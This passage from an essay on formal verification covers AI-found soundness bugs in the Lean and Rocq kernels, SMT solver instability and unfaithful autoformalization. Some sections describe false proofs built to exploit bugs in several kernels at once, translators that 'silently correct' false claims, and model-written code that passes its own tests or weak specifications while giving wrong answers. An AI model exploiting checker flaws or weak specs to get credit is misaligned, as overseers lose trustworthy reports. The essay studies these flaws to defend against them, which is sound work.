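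In March 2026, people using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven soundness bugs in Rocq. Anthropic and Theorem later used Rocq's kernel to check their proofs about 123 libraries. OSV's entry for Rocq up to version 9.2.0 (2026) lists a soundness bug as a security vulnerability. In certain circumstances, the kernel leaves one of its checks off while its settings show the check as on. This can let a false proof through, and Rocq's list of assumptions shows nothing unusual about that proof. No fix was available when Red Hat (2026) recorded the bug.

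These discoveries don't show that any particular proof is wrong. All five Lean bugs need deliberately constructed input, which a large proof written in good faith is unlikely to contain by chance. Each repair also makes it harder to get an invalid proof past the kernel. But finding five bugs in 31 days, after years of use, suggests that stronger models will find more.

### How much belongs in the kernel?

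A smaller kernel has fewer places for a bug. Paulson, who created Isabelle, discussed the Collatz case in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* and objected that Lean's kernel does too much. He acknowledged that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

HOL Light's kernel contains only a few rules of logic, and none of them deal with inductive types. When a user defines a type of trees, an ordinary program outside the kernel builds it from simpler types and proves the facts needed to reason about trees. If a bug makes that program produce an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. Lean's kernel handles inductive types itself and generates the rules for reasoning about them, so a bug in this code can lead directly to a false theorem, as it did in July.

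Lean's kernel used to install the rules it had generated without checking them again. According to Lean's September release notes, it now checks the type of each generated rule and confirms that using the rule preserves types. A faulty rule can now get through only if two separate pieces of code fail, though the change doesn't make the kernel smaller.

Moving more work out of the kernel would also make proofs much longer, because they would have to derive every fact about every data type from a few elementary rules. This matters for Lean and Rocq, which keep complete proofs so that other programs can check them, but not for HOL Light, which discards the steps as Edinburgh LCF did. Lean's larger kernel keeps its stored proofs shorter, which makes them easier to check with a second kernel.

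### Do independent kernels fail independently?

De Moura argues that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the Collatz proof passed both kernels only because each had a different bug. But this method depends on users keeping both kernels up to date. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it, a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. The latest version of nanoda would therefore have rejected Kumar's proof.

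An attacker can look for a bug in each of two kernels and write one proof that exploits both bugs, as the Collatz proof did. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of knowing a usable bug in any given kernel. If the kernels are independent, the chance of knowing one in both of two kernels is 1%, and in all of three, 0.1%. These chances are higher if the kernels tend to have the same bugs. The attacker must still combine the bugs in a single proof.

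The four bugs that could affect a proof checked in a separate process give some evidence about this:

| Bug in the official kernel or runtime | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check on nested inductive types | Did not have it, though an old version accepted the Collatz proof through another bug | Had it too |
| Equality answers that depended on earlier questions | Rejected both false proofs | Not reported |
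| Faulty test of whether something is a proposition | Accepted the false proof | Probably did not have it |
| Overflowing counter in Lean's runtime | Not affected | Not reported |

Nanoda shared one of the four bugs, even though a different person wrote it in a different language. Unrelated programming mistakes would coincide far less often, although four bugs is a small sample. People who implement the same complicated rules can overlook the same case. Lean4lean shared the July bug because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's. According to the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site for Lean kernels, lean4lean "is not really an independent implementation" because it derives from the C++ kernel and probably shares some of its bugs.

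AI may also cause kernels to fail at the same time. Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that the Collatz proof exploited a nanoda bug reported days earlier, but can't rule out that the model had seen the report. Breitner suggests that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available. If so, several people can find bugs in several kernels within a few weeks, before users have installed the fixes.

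### A public set of false proofs

The Lean Kernel Arena gives every kernel the same valid proofs, which it should accept, and invalid proofs, which it should reject. In February 2026, Breitner reported in the Lean Zulip chat that the arena had five kernels, three of them complete. By late November, it listed 36 kernels, including some written in COBOL, Fortran and TeX, and had 150 valid proofs and 97 invalid ones.

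The official kernel now gets all 247 right. Of the 36 kernels, 27 accept none of the invalid proofs, although some give no verdict on certain cases or reject valid proofs. The other nine each accept at least one invalid proof, and six of them accept the same one, which again suggests that different programmers make the same mistakes. Judging by their names, though, these six include two pairs of closely related programs.

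Some kernels also share code, so a user can get fewer independent checks than there are kernels. For example, sonanoda, in the Lean Kernel Arena, is a modified copy of nanoda. A user choosing a second kernel should find out whether it shares code with the first. The developer of kiota, another kernel in the arena, states that it is written from scratch.

Running another kernel need not take long. The fastest in the arena checks all of Mathlib in about 63 seconds of processor time, compared with almost 34 minutes for the official kernel. A team could run several fast kernels in less time than the official one takes.

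Such a collection tests only for mistakes that someone has thought of. The three complete kernels could already pass every test in February, five months before the Collatz proof. Once someone finds a bug, the false proof that exploits it can become a new test, which protects all later kernels against that bug. Lean's developers have done this with one of the August exploits.

### Faults outside the kernel

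A kernel relies on other software, which can also have bugs. The August counter bug was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that manages memory for every Lean program. The counter records how many parts of a program are using a piece of data, and if it overflows, the runtime can release memory that is still in use. The attack needs at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, so the same false proof could pass on a large server and fail on a small laptop. The August release also replaced an old version of GMP, the library Lean uses for arithmetic with very large numbers, because bugs in it could make Lean's results wrong. Kernels that use neither Lean's runtime nor GMP avoid both problems.

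The few-line "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on another bug, this one in a compiled function that cuts pieces out of text, not in the kernel. Trail of Bits found the bug while trying out a code-review tool with GPT-5.6. The proof's list of axioms does show that it relies on the compiler.

A program with a valid proof still depends on other software. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The researcher removed the theorems and documentation because the Claude agent running the tests might have given up early if it knew the code was verified. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times while several tools checked for memory errors.

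A search for memory errors found none in the verified code but found one in Lean's runtime. When a program requested a very large block of memory, the size calculation could wrap around to a small number, and the program would then write far more data than the block could hold. The bug affected every version of Lean up to that time.

They also found that a 156-byte file could stop lean-zip by listing the size of its contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes). The program relied on that figure and ran out of memory. No theorems covered the code that reads archive files, so no proof had failed. Similarly, a 2011 study of C compilers found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified parts.

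The absence of memory errors is only partly due to the proofs, because Lean's type system already prevents many kinds of memory error, and an unverified Lean program might have done well too. The main theorem rules out decompression that returns the wrong data without crashing, which fuzzing was less likely to detect. The two bugs suggest that testers can now concentrate on the runtime and on code that no theorem covers.

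### Verifiers that change their verdict

The SMT solvers behind Dafny and Verus can also cause false rejects. After a programmer renames a variable or moves a lemma, a program that previously verified may no longer do so, even though it is still correct. Researchers call this problem *instability*.

Suppose a simplified solver is given 1,000 facts, two of which together prove the result, and tries pairs in the order listed. If the two useful facts come first, it succeeds immediately. If they come last, it may have to try all 499,500 pairs. Real solvers have much better rules for choosing what to try next, but the order of the facts, the names of variables or a random seed can still affect the choice. If the solver reaches its time limit before finding a proof, it stops and the verifier reports a failure.

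With a fixed seed, the solver is deterministic if it has unlimited time. A time limit makes the verdict depend on the speed of the computer and on what else it is running. Some solvers let users limit the work instead of the time. But Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) point out in *Mariposa* that solvers often count only some of the work, and that different versions may count it differently.

Zhou and colleagues built a tool that makes harmless changes to a query and runs the solver on the results. It shuffles the order of the facts, renames symbols or changes the random seed, and produces 60 variants by each method. They count a query as unstable if the solver proves some variants but not others within 60 seconds, and they use statistical tests to exclude queries that almost always pass or almost always fail. They tested 17,043 queries from six verification projects. With the newest solver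 version, about 440 queries (2.6%) were unstable, and the share in one project was 5.0%. Upgrading the solver often made a project less stable.

These small percentages matter because a program verifies only if every query passes. Suppose an upgrade disturbs 50 unstable queries, each of which has a 90% chance of passing. The chance that all 50 pass is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Someone then has to repair the failures, often in proofs that someone else wrote.

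Later measurements vary widely. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) used the Mariposa method and found no unstable queries among 363 from IronKV and 5 among 1,472 from Splinter, both projects verified with Verus. Verus seems to produce more stable queries than other verifiers of its kind. In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) ran 60,000 reordered queries on the solvers Z3 and cvc5. Between 0% and 9% of randomly selected queries were unstable, depending on the solver and the source. With Z3, 29% of difficult queries from *model checking*, which searches a program's possible states for errors, were unstable. They used a 20-minute limit and a different definition of instability, so their figures don't show a trend since 2023. They also found that harder queries tend to be less stable.

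### What instability means for model-written proofs

The same problem affects proofs that models write. *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025), which tests language models on competition mathematics in Dafny, reports that minor changes in the order of assertions made verification fail. A model may therefore write a correct proof that the verifier rejects.

Retrying can hide a solver's sensitivity to how a proof is written. Suppose the solver accepts only 10% of the equivalent ways to write a certain proof. A model that tries ten of them at random has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted. If the solver is sound, the accepted proof is correct, but an edit that reshuffles the query has a 90% chance of making the solver reject it. A team that keeps the first version that passes will collect such fragile proofs without noticing. It can detect them by testing each accepted proof with several seeds and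 orderings. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) adds that the complete program must also pass under Dafny's normal configuration, even if its parts have been verified separately.

De Moura created Z3 before Lean. According to the Lean project, Z3 worked well for finding bugs at Microsoft, but small edits to the code too easily broke its proofs of whole programs. He began Lean in 2013 to combine automatic proof search with proofs that people guide. A Lean tactic can also fail after an edit, but once it has produced a complete proof, the kernel checks that proof without repeating the search.

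### Can the solvers be repaired?

In *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues argue that most instability comes from fixable engineering mistakes. They traced 11 unstable queries to their causes. Six were unstable because of bugs in Z3, two because of unsuitable settings, and three because users misunderstood how the solver treats certain hints. For three of the queries, every variant had run past the 60-second limit, but Z3 solved them in less than a second after the repairs.

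They did not choose the 11 queries systematically, so the same causes may not explain most other cases. Each query also took several days of expert work. But their result shows that "too hard for the solver" can be the wrong diagnosis. Mariposa had labelled those three queries unsolvable because no variant passed in time.

Irrelevant facts appear to be a larger cause. *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2024) attributes 78% of the instability in existing sets of queries to facts that the proof doesn't need. In the simplified solver above, removing the 998 useless facts would leave one pair to try, whatever the order. *Cazamariposas* (Zhou, Shah and colleagues) instead diagnoses and repairs particular failures. *Instability Track for SMT-COMP* (Shah, Zhou and colleagues) proposes that the annual solver competition also score stability,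 because developers tend to improve what competitions measure.

All of these methods still depend on the solver being correct. Z3 has 519,367 lines of code and cvc5 has 358,294. Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026) note in *Sundance* that researchers have found bugs in existing solvers. Their own solver, also called Sundance, has 13,612 lines. Each time it reports that a program meets its specification, it writes a proof for a separate checker to verify.

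They compared the solvers on 4,086 Verus queries that they had not used while developing Sundance:

| Solver | Solved within 10 seconds | Solved within 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| cvc5 | 90.5% | 95.3% |
| Sundance | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| Z3, writing proofs | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| Alt-Ergo | 77.4% | 82.8% |

When Z3 had to write proofs, extending the time limit from ten seconds to a minute changed the result for 15% of the queries and moved Z3 from behind Sundance to ahead of it. Without proofs, Z3 solves nearly all of these queries, but they come from projects that people had already verified with Z3, so this is weak evidence of how it would do on new ones. Sundance does worse on other verifiers' queries, solving 73.7% of those from Dafny and 56.7% of those from the similar language F*. A team that switched to Sundance would reduce its trusted base but would have to rewrite some proofs that now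 pass.

Checking the proof of a query doesn't check the translation from the program into the query. In an example from Shah and colleagues, a short Verus function that finds an upper bound for a list of numbers produces a query about 6,000 lines long, because Verus includes a large set of standard axioms about lists and other common data. If one of those axioms is wrong, or the translation misstates what the function does, the solver can give a valid proof of the wrong claim.

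## Who checks that the right statement was proved?

A kernel compares a proof with a formal statement, so an accepted proof is only as useful as that statement. On the Xena Project blog, Buzzard shows how easily a statement can go wrong. This line of Lean looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

Suppose someone states Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as "for all a, b, c and n in ℕ, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ". This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0, and when a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, both sides equal 0. It still compiles, because Lean checks only that a statement is well formed.

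Somebody trying to prove the statement would notice this mistake. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. A 2026 lecture at VIASM, a mathematics institute in Hanoi, includes a formal version of "every prime greater than 2 is odd" with the added condition that the prime equals 4. No prime equals 4, so the theorem covers no cases and is trivial to prove.

The order of the words can matter as much as a missing condition. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) discusses the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. For example, an unbroken curve over an interval that includes both ends must have a highest point. A correct translation says there is a point x where the function is at least as high as at every point y. If a model swaps the two parts, the translation says that for every y there is an x where the function is at least as high as at y.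 That is true of any function, because x can be y itself.

### Why the checker can't notice

Suppose one mathematician asks a model to prove that there are infinitely many odd numbers, and another asks for a proof that there are infinitely many primes. By mistake, the model sends both the same file, which contains a valid proof about primes. A deterministic checker must give the same verdict on the file both times, although the file answers only the second request. Improving the checker can't help, because nothing in the file records what each person wanted. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) uses the same two statements to show that Lean doesn't protect against such a swap.

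If the checker also received the original request in English, something would have to judge whether the English and the Lean mean the same thing, and nobody has a complete set of rules for that. A language model can compare them, but its verdict is also a random sample.

### When a model writes the statement

The argument that a sound checker makes the generator's variation harmless assumes a fixed requirement, R. If a language model writes R, it may write a different requirement on each run, and the checker will enforce whichever one it receives.

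Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level statements compiled in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful. About a third of the translations that compiled therefore had a different meaning from the original. The instructions in *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a study of such translations, tell the agent to finish only when its statement both compiles and is faithful. The agent can run Lean to check that the statement compiles, but it has only its own judgement to decide whether the statement is faithful.

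*FaithformBench* (Cornish et al., 2026) tested translators on deliberately wrong steps, such as "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. A translation model called Kimina made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the translated statement was vacuously true and therefore provable, even though the original step was false. Cornish and colleagues found this *silent correction*, as they call it, in every specially trained translator they tested, and it was worst in those that were best at translating correct statements.

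When a benchmark includes a step known to be wrong, researchers can use Lean to detect when a model has silently corrected it in translation, because a faithful translation would be false. In ordinary use, people ask for a proof because they don't yet know whether the claim is true, so a proof alone doesn't show them whether the model corrected the claim.

Retrying makes the problem worse. Suppose a model translates a hard theorem faithfully 90% of the time and turns it into something trivial the other 10%. If it can prove the faithful version in 1% of attempts and the trivial version every time, 1,000 attempts at translating and proving the theorem produce 9 proofs of the right statement and 100 of the trivial one. About 92% of the accepted proofs then prove the wrong statement, even though the checker worked correctly. A team can avoid this by settling the statement before searching for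 a proof, as with comparator's challenge file.

### What the celebrated proofs state

Buzzard estimates that for about 38 (13%) of the 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that the code did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls this an impressive achievement in itself. A reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think that Lean had checked the whole conjecture.

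A formal theorem can also cover less than its paper and still settle a famous question. On 4 December 2026, OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, with a Lean proof that the conjecture is false. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean theorem concerns one space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One such space is enough to refute the conjecture. The papers also state that infinitely many exist, which the Lean theorem does not cover.

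A short statement may depend on long definitions. Axiom Math has published a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The list includes 26 "sporadic" groups that fit no general pattern, and Mathlib does not yet define most of them. The file with the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library written by AI. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that the theorem's statement depends on. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

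Buzzard considers the proof by Axiom's system by far the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, a real sporadic group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But the proof wouldn't reveal a definition that was too broad, because covering extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove.

An open conjecture has no proof, so it lacks even this evidence. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, proposed for Google DeepMind's collection of open problems, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

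### Does a Lean proof confirm the paper?

Bastounis and colleagues focus mainly on the written argument that accompanies a formal proof. In one experiment, they gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof incorrectly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. They asked the model to write the argument in Lean, and it returned a correct proof using the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this proof, so the theorem is true, but the written argument is still wrong.

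They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a function up to order m by those of another function up to order m + 4. The closest Lean lemma needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it is weaker, but it is still strong enough for the final theorem. For another estimate, the paper and the Lean code prove different bounds by different methods.

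Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but argue that OpenAI's paper still needs ordinary peer review because Lean has checked a different argument. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. The difference matters to mathematicians who want to learn from the paper or reuse one of its lemmas. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) treats whether the written and formal proofs match as a separate problem, and proposes splitting the written proof into segments so that each step corresponds to a formal one.

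### Is faithful translation harder than any computation?

Bastounis and colleagues also claim, more generally, that faithful translation from prose is harder than any computational problem, but their proof uses definitions that may not define anything.

Suppose a textbook gives a polynomial p and defines s as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(s + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but s and r do not exist if the equation has a solution for every n. Bastounis and colleagues hold that in that case the statement has no faithful translation.

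The equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 is such a case, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 always solve it. Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. This makes s equal to 0 and r equal to 1, so Lean can still accept a proof of the translated statement.

A faithful translator would therefore have to find out whether s exists. This is harder than the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program ever finishes. No program can always answer that question, but suppose we had a device that could. For any particular n, we could use it to determine whether the equation has a solution, because a program that searches for one finishes only if there is one. But we would have to check n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and if every n had a solution, we would never finish. Bastounis and colleagues prove that, with nine or more unknowns besides n, no method using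 the device can answer correctly for every polynomial. They also add further layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition to construct problems that ever more powerful devices cannot solve.

They use "any computational problem" to mean any problem at a finite level of this hierarchy. The theorem applies to a translator that must always give either a faithful translation or the verdict that none exists, not to one that may reply "I don't know". Bastounis and colleagues say a translator must sometimes give that reply. Rice's theorem likewise rules out a perfect checker for all programs, but people still verify particular programs.

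The result also depends on the rule that a translator must refuse a defective text. For Cornish and colleagues, a faithful translation of a false claim is a false formal statement. By that standard, a translator could write "there is a smallest such number" as a claim and leave others to prove or refute it. The undecidable question would then be whether the textbook is right, not what it means. Careful authors also usually prove that an object exists before they name it, and a translator can use that proof as a certificate.

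The theorem is therefore weak evidence of how often translators fail on real texts. Better evidence comes from a project that Meta announced in spring 2026, which translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Meta relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Lean users soon found serious errors. Meta reported that it had formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find any that were accurate. Brian Nugent found that the statements Meta had proved from a book on algebraic geometry were exactly the ones already in Mathlib.

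### An objection from 1979

Computer scientists argued about this long before language models existed. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis presented a version of *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* in 1977 and published the well-known version in 1979. The 1977 version opens with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who asked how anyone could show that a precise definition is the same as a vague intuition.

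DeMillo and colleagues argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process of reading the proof, criticising it, simplifying it and using the result in their own work, which tends to expose errors. They said that proofs about programs never go through this process because they are so long and dull that nobody reads them, and concluded that program verification was "bound to fail" in its primary purpose. The paper remained controversial for decades. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, recounts that when the Harvard computer scientist Harry Lewis chose it for a collection of classic papers, a colleague complained of "polemical overreach".

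In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply the argument to the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October. They call the release industrial pollution because so many unread results use up mathematicians' limited attention. They say automated proof has three fatal weaknesses, which they call specification, regress and utility.

Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, revisits the old paper at a time when engineers have become enthusiastic about verification. Gavran attributes this enthusiasm mainly to AI, which has made verification both easier and more necessary. Gavran adds that once writing software takes little time, most of the remaining gains will come from making sure it is correct.

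These changes answer much of the 1979 argument about proofs but not Rosser's question about definitions. A kernel can check a proof in place of human readers, but people still have to check the definitions. Buzzard trusts Mathlib because human experts check it carefully, and mathematicians who build on its definitions have a good chance of noticing if one is wrong. Tau Ceti's sporadic groups have not yet been scrutinized in this way.

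### What "verified" means for a program

Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, point out that a proof about software leaves open whether the formal model matches the code and whether the specification matches what people want.

Etcd is a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how Etcd implements Raft, a published method for keeping such copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. On the SysMoBench benchmark, leading language models scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for matching the real program.

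The second question arises even when the model is accurate. A developer might prove that a queue shared by several threads never misuses memory, that its items leave in the order they arrived, or that no thread can block all the others. Someone could call the queue "verified" after any one of these proofs, even if it failed the other two requirements.

Keles would therefore drop the phrase "formally verified software" and have people name the properties they verified. When CompCert and seL4 were rare achievements, readers could assume the properties were worth having, because the researchers' reputations depended on it and other experts reviewed the work. Even so, both had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "verified" software by a thousand, far more than those reviewers could examine. Keles also doubts that one standard of correctness fits all software, comparing a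 database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat.

### Ways to audit a specification

The most direct remedy is for people to read the statement and its definitions and let the kernel check the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an OpenAI release that makes this easier. A file lists the twelve main results with the name and location of each Lean theorem, so a reader can compare twelve statements instead of working through 249 pages. The file gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", so human review had not yet begun. Buzzard expects any mathematician who knows Lean to spot the zero in the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the 5,600 lines of group definitions need a very patient specialist.

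Readers can also test a specification on examples, including wrong answers that it should reject. For instance, the weak sorting rule described earlier fails this test because it accepts an empty list as the sorted version of any list.

A program can generate such examples automatically. The blog Proofs and Intuitions (2026) reports that property-based testing found overly weak specifications in 10% of cases in leading benchmarks for verified code. A model tested on these benchmarks could therefore have earned credit for a program that gives wrong answers.

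Similar tests work for theorems. One is to look for a single case that meets all of a theorem's conditions. Failing to find one would raise suspicion about both the prime that equals 4 and the natural number x with 3ˣ = 5. Definitions can be tested against known facts. The smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, so a definition of it that gives any other number must be wrong. But if a model misunderstands a request and also writes the tests, the tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding. Asking a model to judge the specification is not enough either. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which model judges missed a quarter of the faulty Verus specifications that models had written.

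Another approach is to have two models translate the same request and compare the results. *FCP* (Shashank, 2026) describes a system in which neither model is given the other's translation or the program under test. A solver then searches for a behaviour that one translation allows and the other forbids. If it finds one, at least one translation is wrong, and the person who made the request can judge that concrete example without reading any formal logic.

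Shashank's system also checks for contradictory requirements. For example, a shop offers free shipping on orders of $50 or more, and also requires that adding items never lower the total charge. A $49.99 order costs $54.98 with shipping, while a $50.00 order costs $50.00, so no program can satisfy both rules. The system found these two orders before any code existed, and requested a decision on which rule should take priority. Three language models also detected the conflict, but each resolved it differently, then wrote between 134 and 745 tests for its own code, all of which passed.

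Across ten programming tasks, each with a planted conflict, the models' code violated the request in 33 places and still passed its own tests every time. Shashank's system wrongly certified 3 of the 33 violations. All three came from one task, in which both translators and all three models interpreted an ambiguous phrase the same way. Another interpretation of the phrase exposed them. Ten tasks with planted conflicts are too few to give a general error rate, but the study shows that models can agree on a wrong interpretation.

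Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, compare translations with the original prose phrase by phrase. Their benchmark has 460 statements, with 4,982 links between phrases in the prose and the matching Lean code. A label on each link shows where a translation goes wrong, which a single verdict on the whole statement can't do. Finding the right links was difficult when they depended on context from elsewhere in the text.

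A system called Astrogator instead lets users confirm the specification themselves. It checks model-written code for Ansible, a language administrators use to set up and manage computers. The specification is a query in a formal language that resembles English, so users can read it and check that it matches what they want. A fixed program then works out what the Ansible code would do and compares this with the query. A knowledge base supplies technical details that differ between computer systems, so users can leave them out of the query.

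In a test with 21 programming tasks, Astrogator verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%, so it may have accepted up to 8% of the incorrect programs. At these rates, if half of a model's programs are correct, at most about 9% of the accepted programs will be wrong. If only a tenth are correct, up to 46% of the accepted programs could be wrong.

The method suits Ansible because administrators mostly ask for a limited range of actions, such as installing a package or changing a file. Using it in another field would require a new query language and a new knowledge base. Any mistake in either would become part of the trusted base, and the user who confirms the query would be unlikely to notice it.

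## What is done when a requirement cannot be written as an exact rule?

Administrators can confirm an Astrogator query because they can say exactly which actions they want, but nobody can write such a query for fairness. Suppose a newspaper asks a model for a report on the Philippine economy. The report gives growth figures, quotes the finance minister and cites a dozen publications. The editor wants every detail to be accurate and the report as a whole to be fair.

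Ordinary code can check many of the details. It can look up each figure in a database, search the speech's transcript for each quotation, and confirm that each cited publication exists and has the stated date.

These checks don't show that the report is fair. A writer can make a bad decade look good with three accurate figures from its best year. A quotation can match the transcript word for word but leave out the next sentence, in which the minister qualifies it. Practical systems therefore use code to check the requirements that can be written as exact rules, and leave the rest to a model or a person. If the code runs first, the model gets a narrower question, such as whether a passage the code has found supports the sentence that cites it. The model may still answer wrongly, but the code will already have rejected any quotation that isn't in the transcript.

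### Proof-Carrying Numbers

A model can miscopy a figure it has just looked up. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, Solatorio (2025) proposes that a program check each number just before the reader sees it.

In Solatorio's demonstration, a model queries a database for Philippine economic growth in 2024 and gets a record with the identifier 0328 and the value 5.69201612823412%. The model is instructed to put every number from the database inside a tag that contains the record's identifier, and it writes 5.69 in the tag. The program that displays the answer looks up record 0328 and compares the two numbers. The rule requires an exact match, so the program displays a warning. Publishers can choose a looser rule, such as one that allows rounding, or one that allows a small error if the text says "about".

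The display program, not the model, runs this check. The program adds its own mark to a number only after a successful comparison, so a tick or the word "verified" written by the model does not show that the number passed.

A number without a tag stays unmarked, because the program has no record to compare it with. If the program marked every number unless it found an error, an invented figure without a tag would be marked too. Under Solatorio's rule, a missing tag can only cause a false reject, in which a correct number is left unmarked.

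The guarantee is only as good as the comparison rule. Solatorio's rounding rule rounds both numbers before comparing them. If it allowed rounding to whole numbers, "6.4%" would get the mark, because 6.4 and 5.69 both round to 6. A safer rule would round only the stored value and require the displayed number to equal the result. The program also ignores the surrounding sentence, so "inflation was 5.7%" could get a mark from the growth record, though readers can inspect that record. The method does not yet cover calculated figures, such as a five-year average.

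### Proofs that depend on a model's judgement

Koomullil, whose system blocks unsafe file operations, also designed a certificate for statements in words. One model splits a report into separate claims, each with a weight. Another compares each claim with the sources and scores how strongly they support it and how strongly they contradict it. Fixed arithmetic then labels each claim as supported, contradicted, both (disputed) or neither, and adds up the weights. The system releases the report only if enough of the weight is supported and no more than, say, 5% is contradicted or disputed.

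Suppose the sources support nine of the report's ten equally weighted claims and contradict the other. A system that measured only support would score the report 90% and might release it. Koomullil's system would block it, because 10% is over the limit for contradicted claims.

Koomullil draws a *trust boundary* between the models and the part that Lean checks. The certificate lists the models' judgements as named assumptions. For the report, these are that the separate claims together capture the report's content, and that the scores for support and contradiction are right. The trusted base also includes Lean's kernel and standard axioms and, for some certificates, mathematical and cryptographic facts that Koomullil has not yet proved in Lean. The certificate therefore states that, if the models judged correctly, the sources contradict or dispute at most 5% of the report by weight. An auditor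 still needs separate evidence that the models judge well.

Koomullil tested this certificate on answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several texts. The certificate blocked all 264 answers that contained a planted contradiction and 6.4% of 203 unaltered answers. A simpler check that used only the model's contradiction scores blocked 97.7% of the contradictory answers and 4.4% of the unaltered ones, so most of the detection came from those scores. The full certificate caught six more contradictions and wrongly blocked about four more unaltered answers.

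The perfect result is also partly circular. A planted contradiction counted only if at least two of three models recognised it, which excluded 36 of the 300 candidates. One of the three was GPT-5, which also produced the scores for the certificate, so the test was less likely to include contradictions that GPT-5 tends to miss. Koomullil also reworded three of the six hypotheses after earlier runs.

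Another of Koomullil's certificates covers searches for source material. It sets a calculated limit on how much any of a listed set of rewordings can change how well a query matches a document. This is most useful if rewordings affect the search less than real changes of meaning do. With the better of two search models, they did for only 30% of the short questions tested, but for all 64 long paragraphs.

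A third kind of certificate records that an agent's action met the written conditions before and after it ran. This check missed six unsafe file operations, five of which were deletions that stayed within the rule's limit of five files.

### Translating a policy into logic

The newspaper could write down part of what it means by fairness. Suppose its policy is that a report criticising a ministry may run without the ministry's reply only if the ministry sent none within two days. A solver can apply this rule once someone has translated it and the facts into logic.

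Amazon Web Services sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which uses language models to translate natural language into logic and an SMT solver to make the decision. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) first described the method. A later version with the same title (An, Bayless and colleagues) gives fuller results.

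The service first translates the whole policy into variables and rules, which people can test and correct. Then, for each question and answer, three models independently translate the text into facts and a conclusion. The solver compares the translations by meaning, not wording. By default, all three must agree before the solver's verdict counts.

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The conclusion follows from the policy and the facts |
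| Invalid | The conclusion contradicts them |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false, depending on facts not given |
| Impossible | The facts themselves contradict the policy |
| Translation ambiguous | The models' translations disagree |
| No translations | The policy has no variables for what the text says |
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long or complicated to process |

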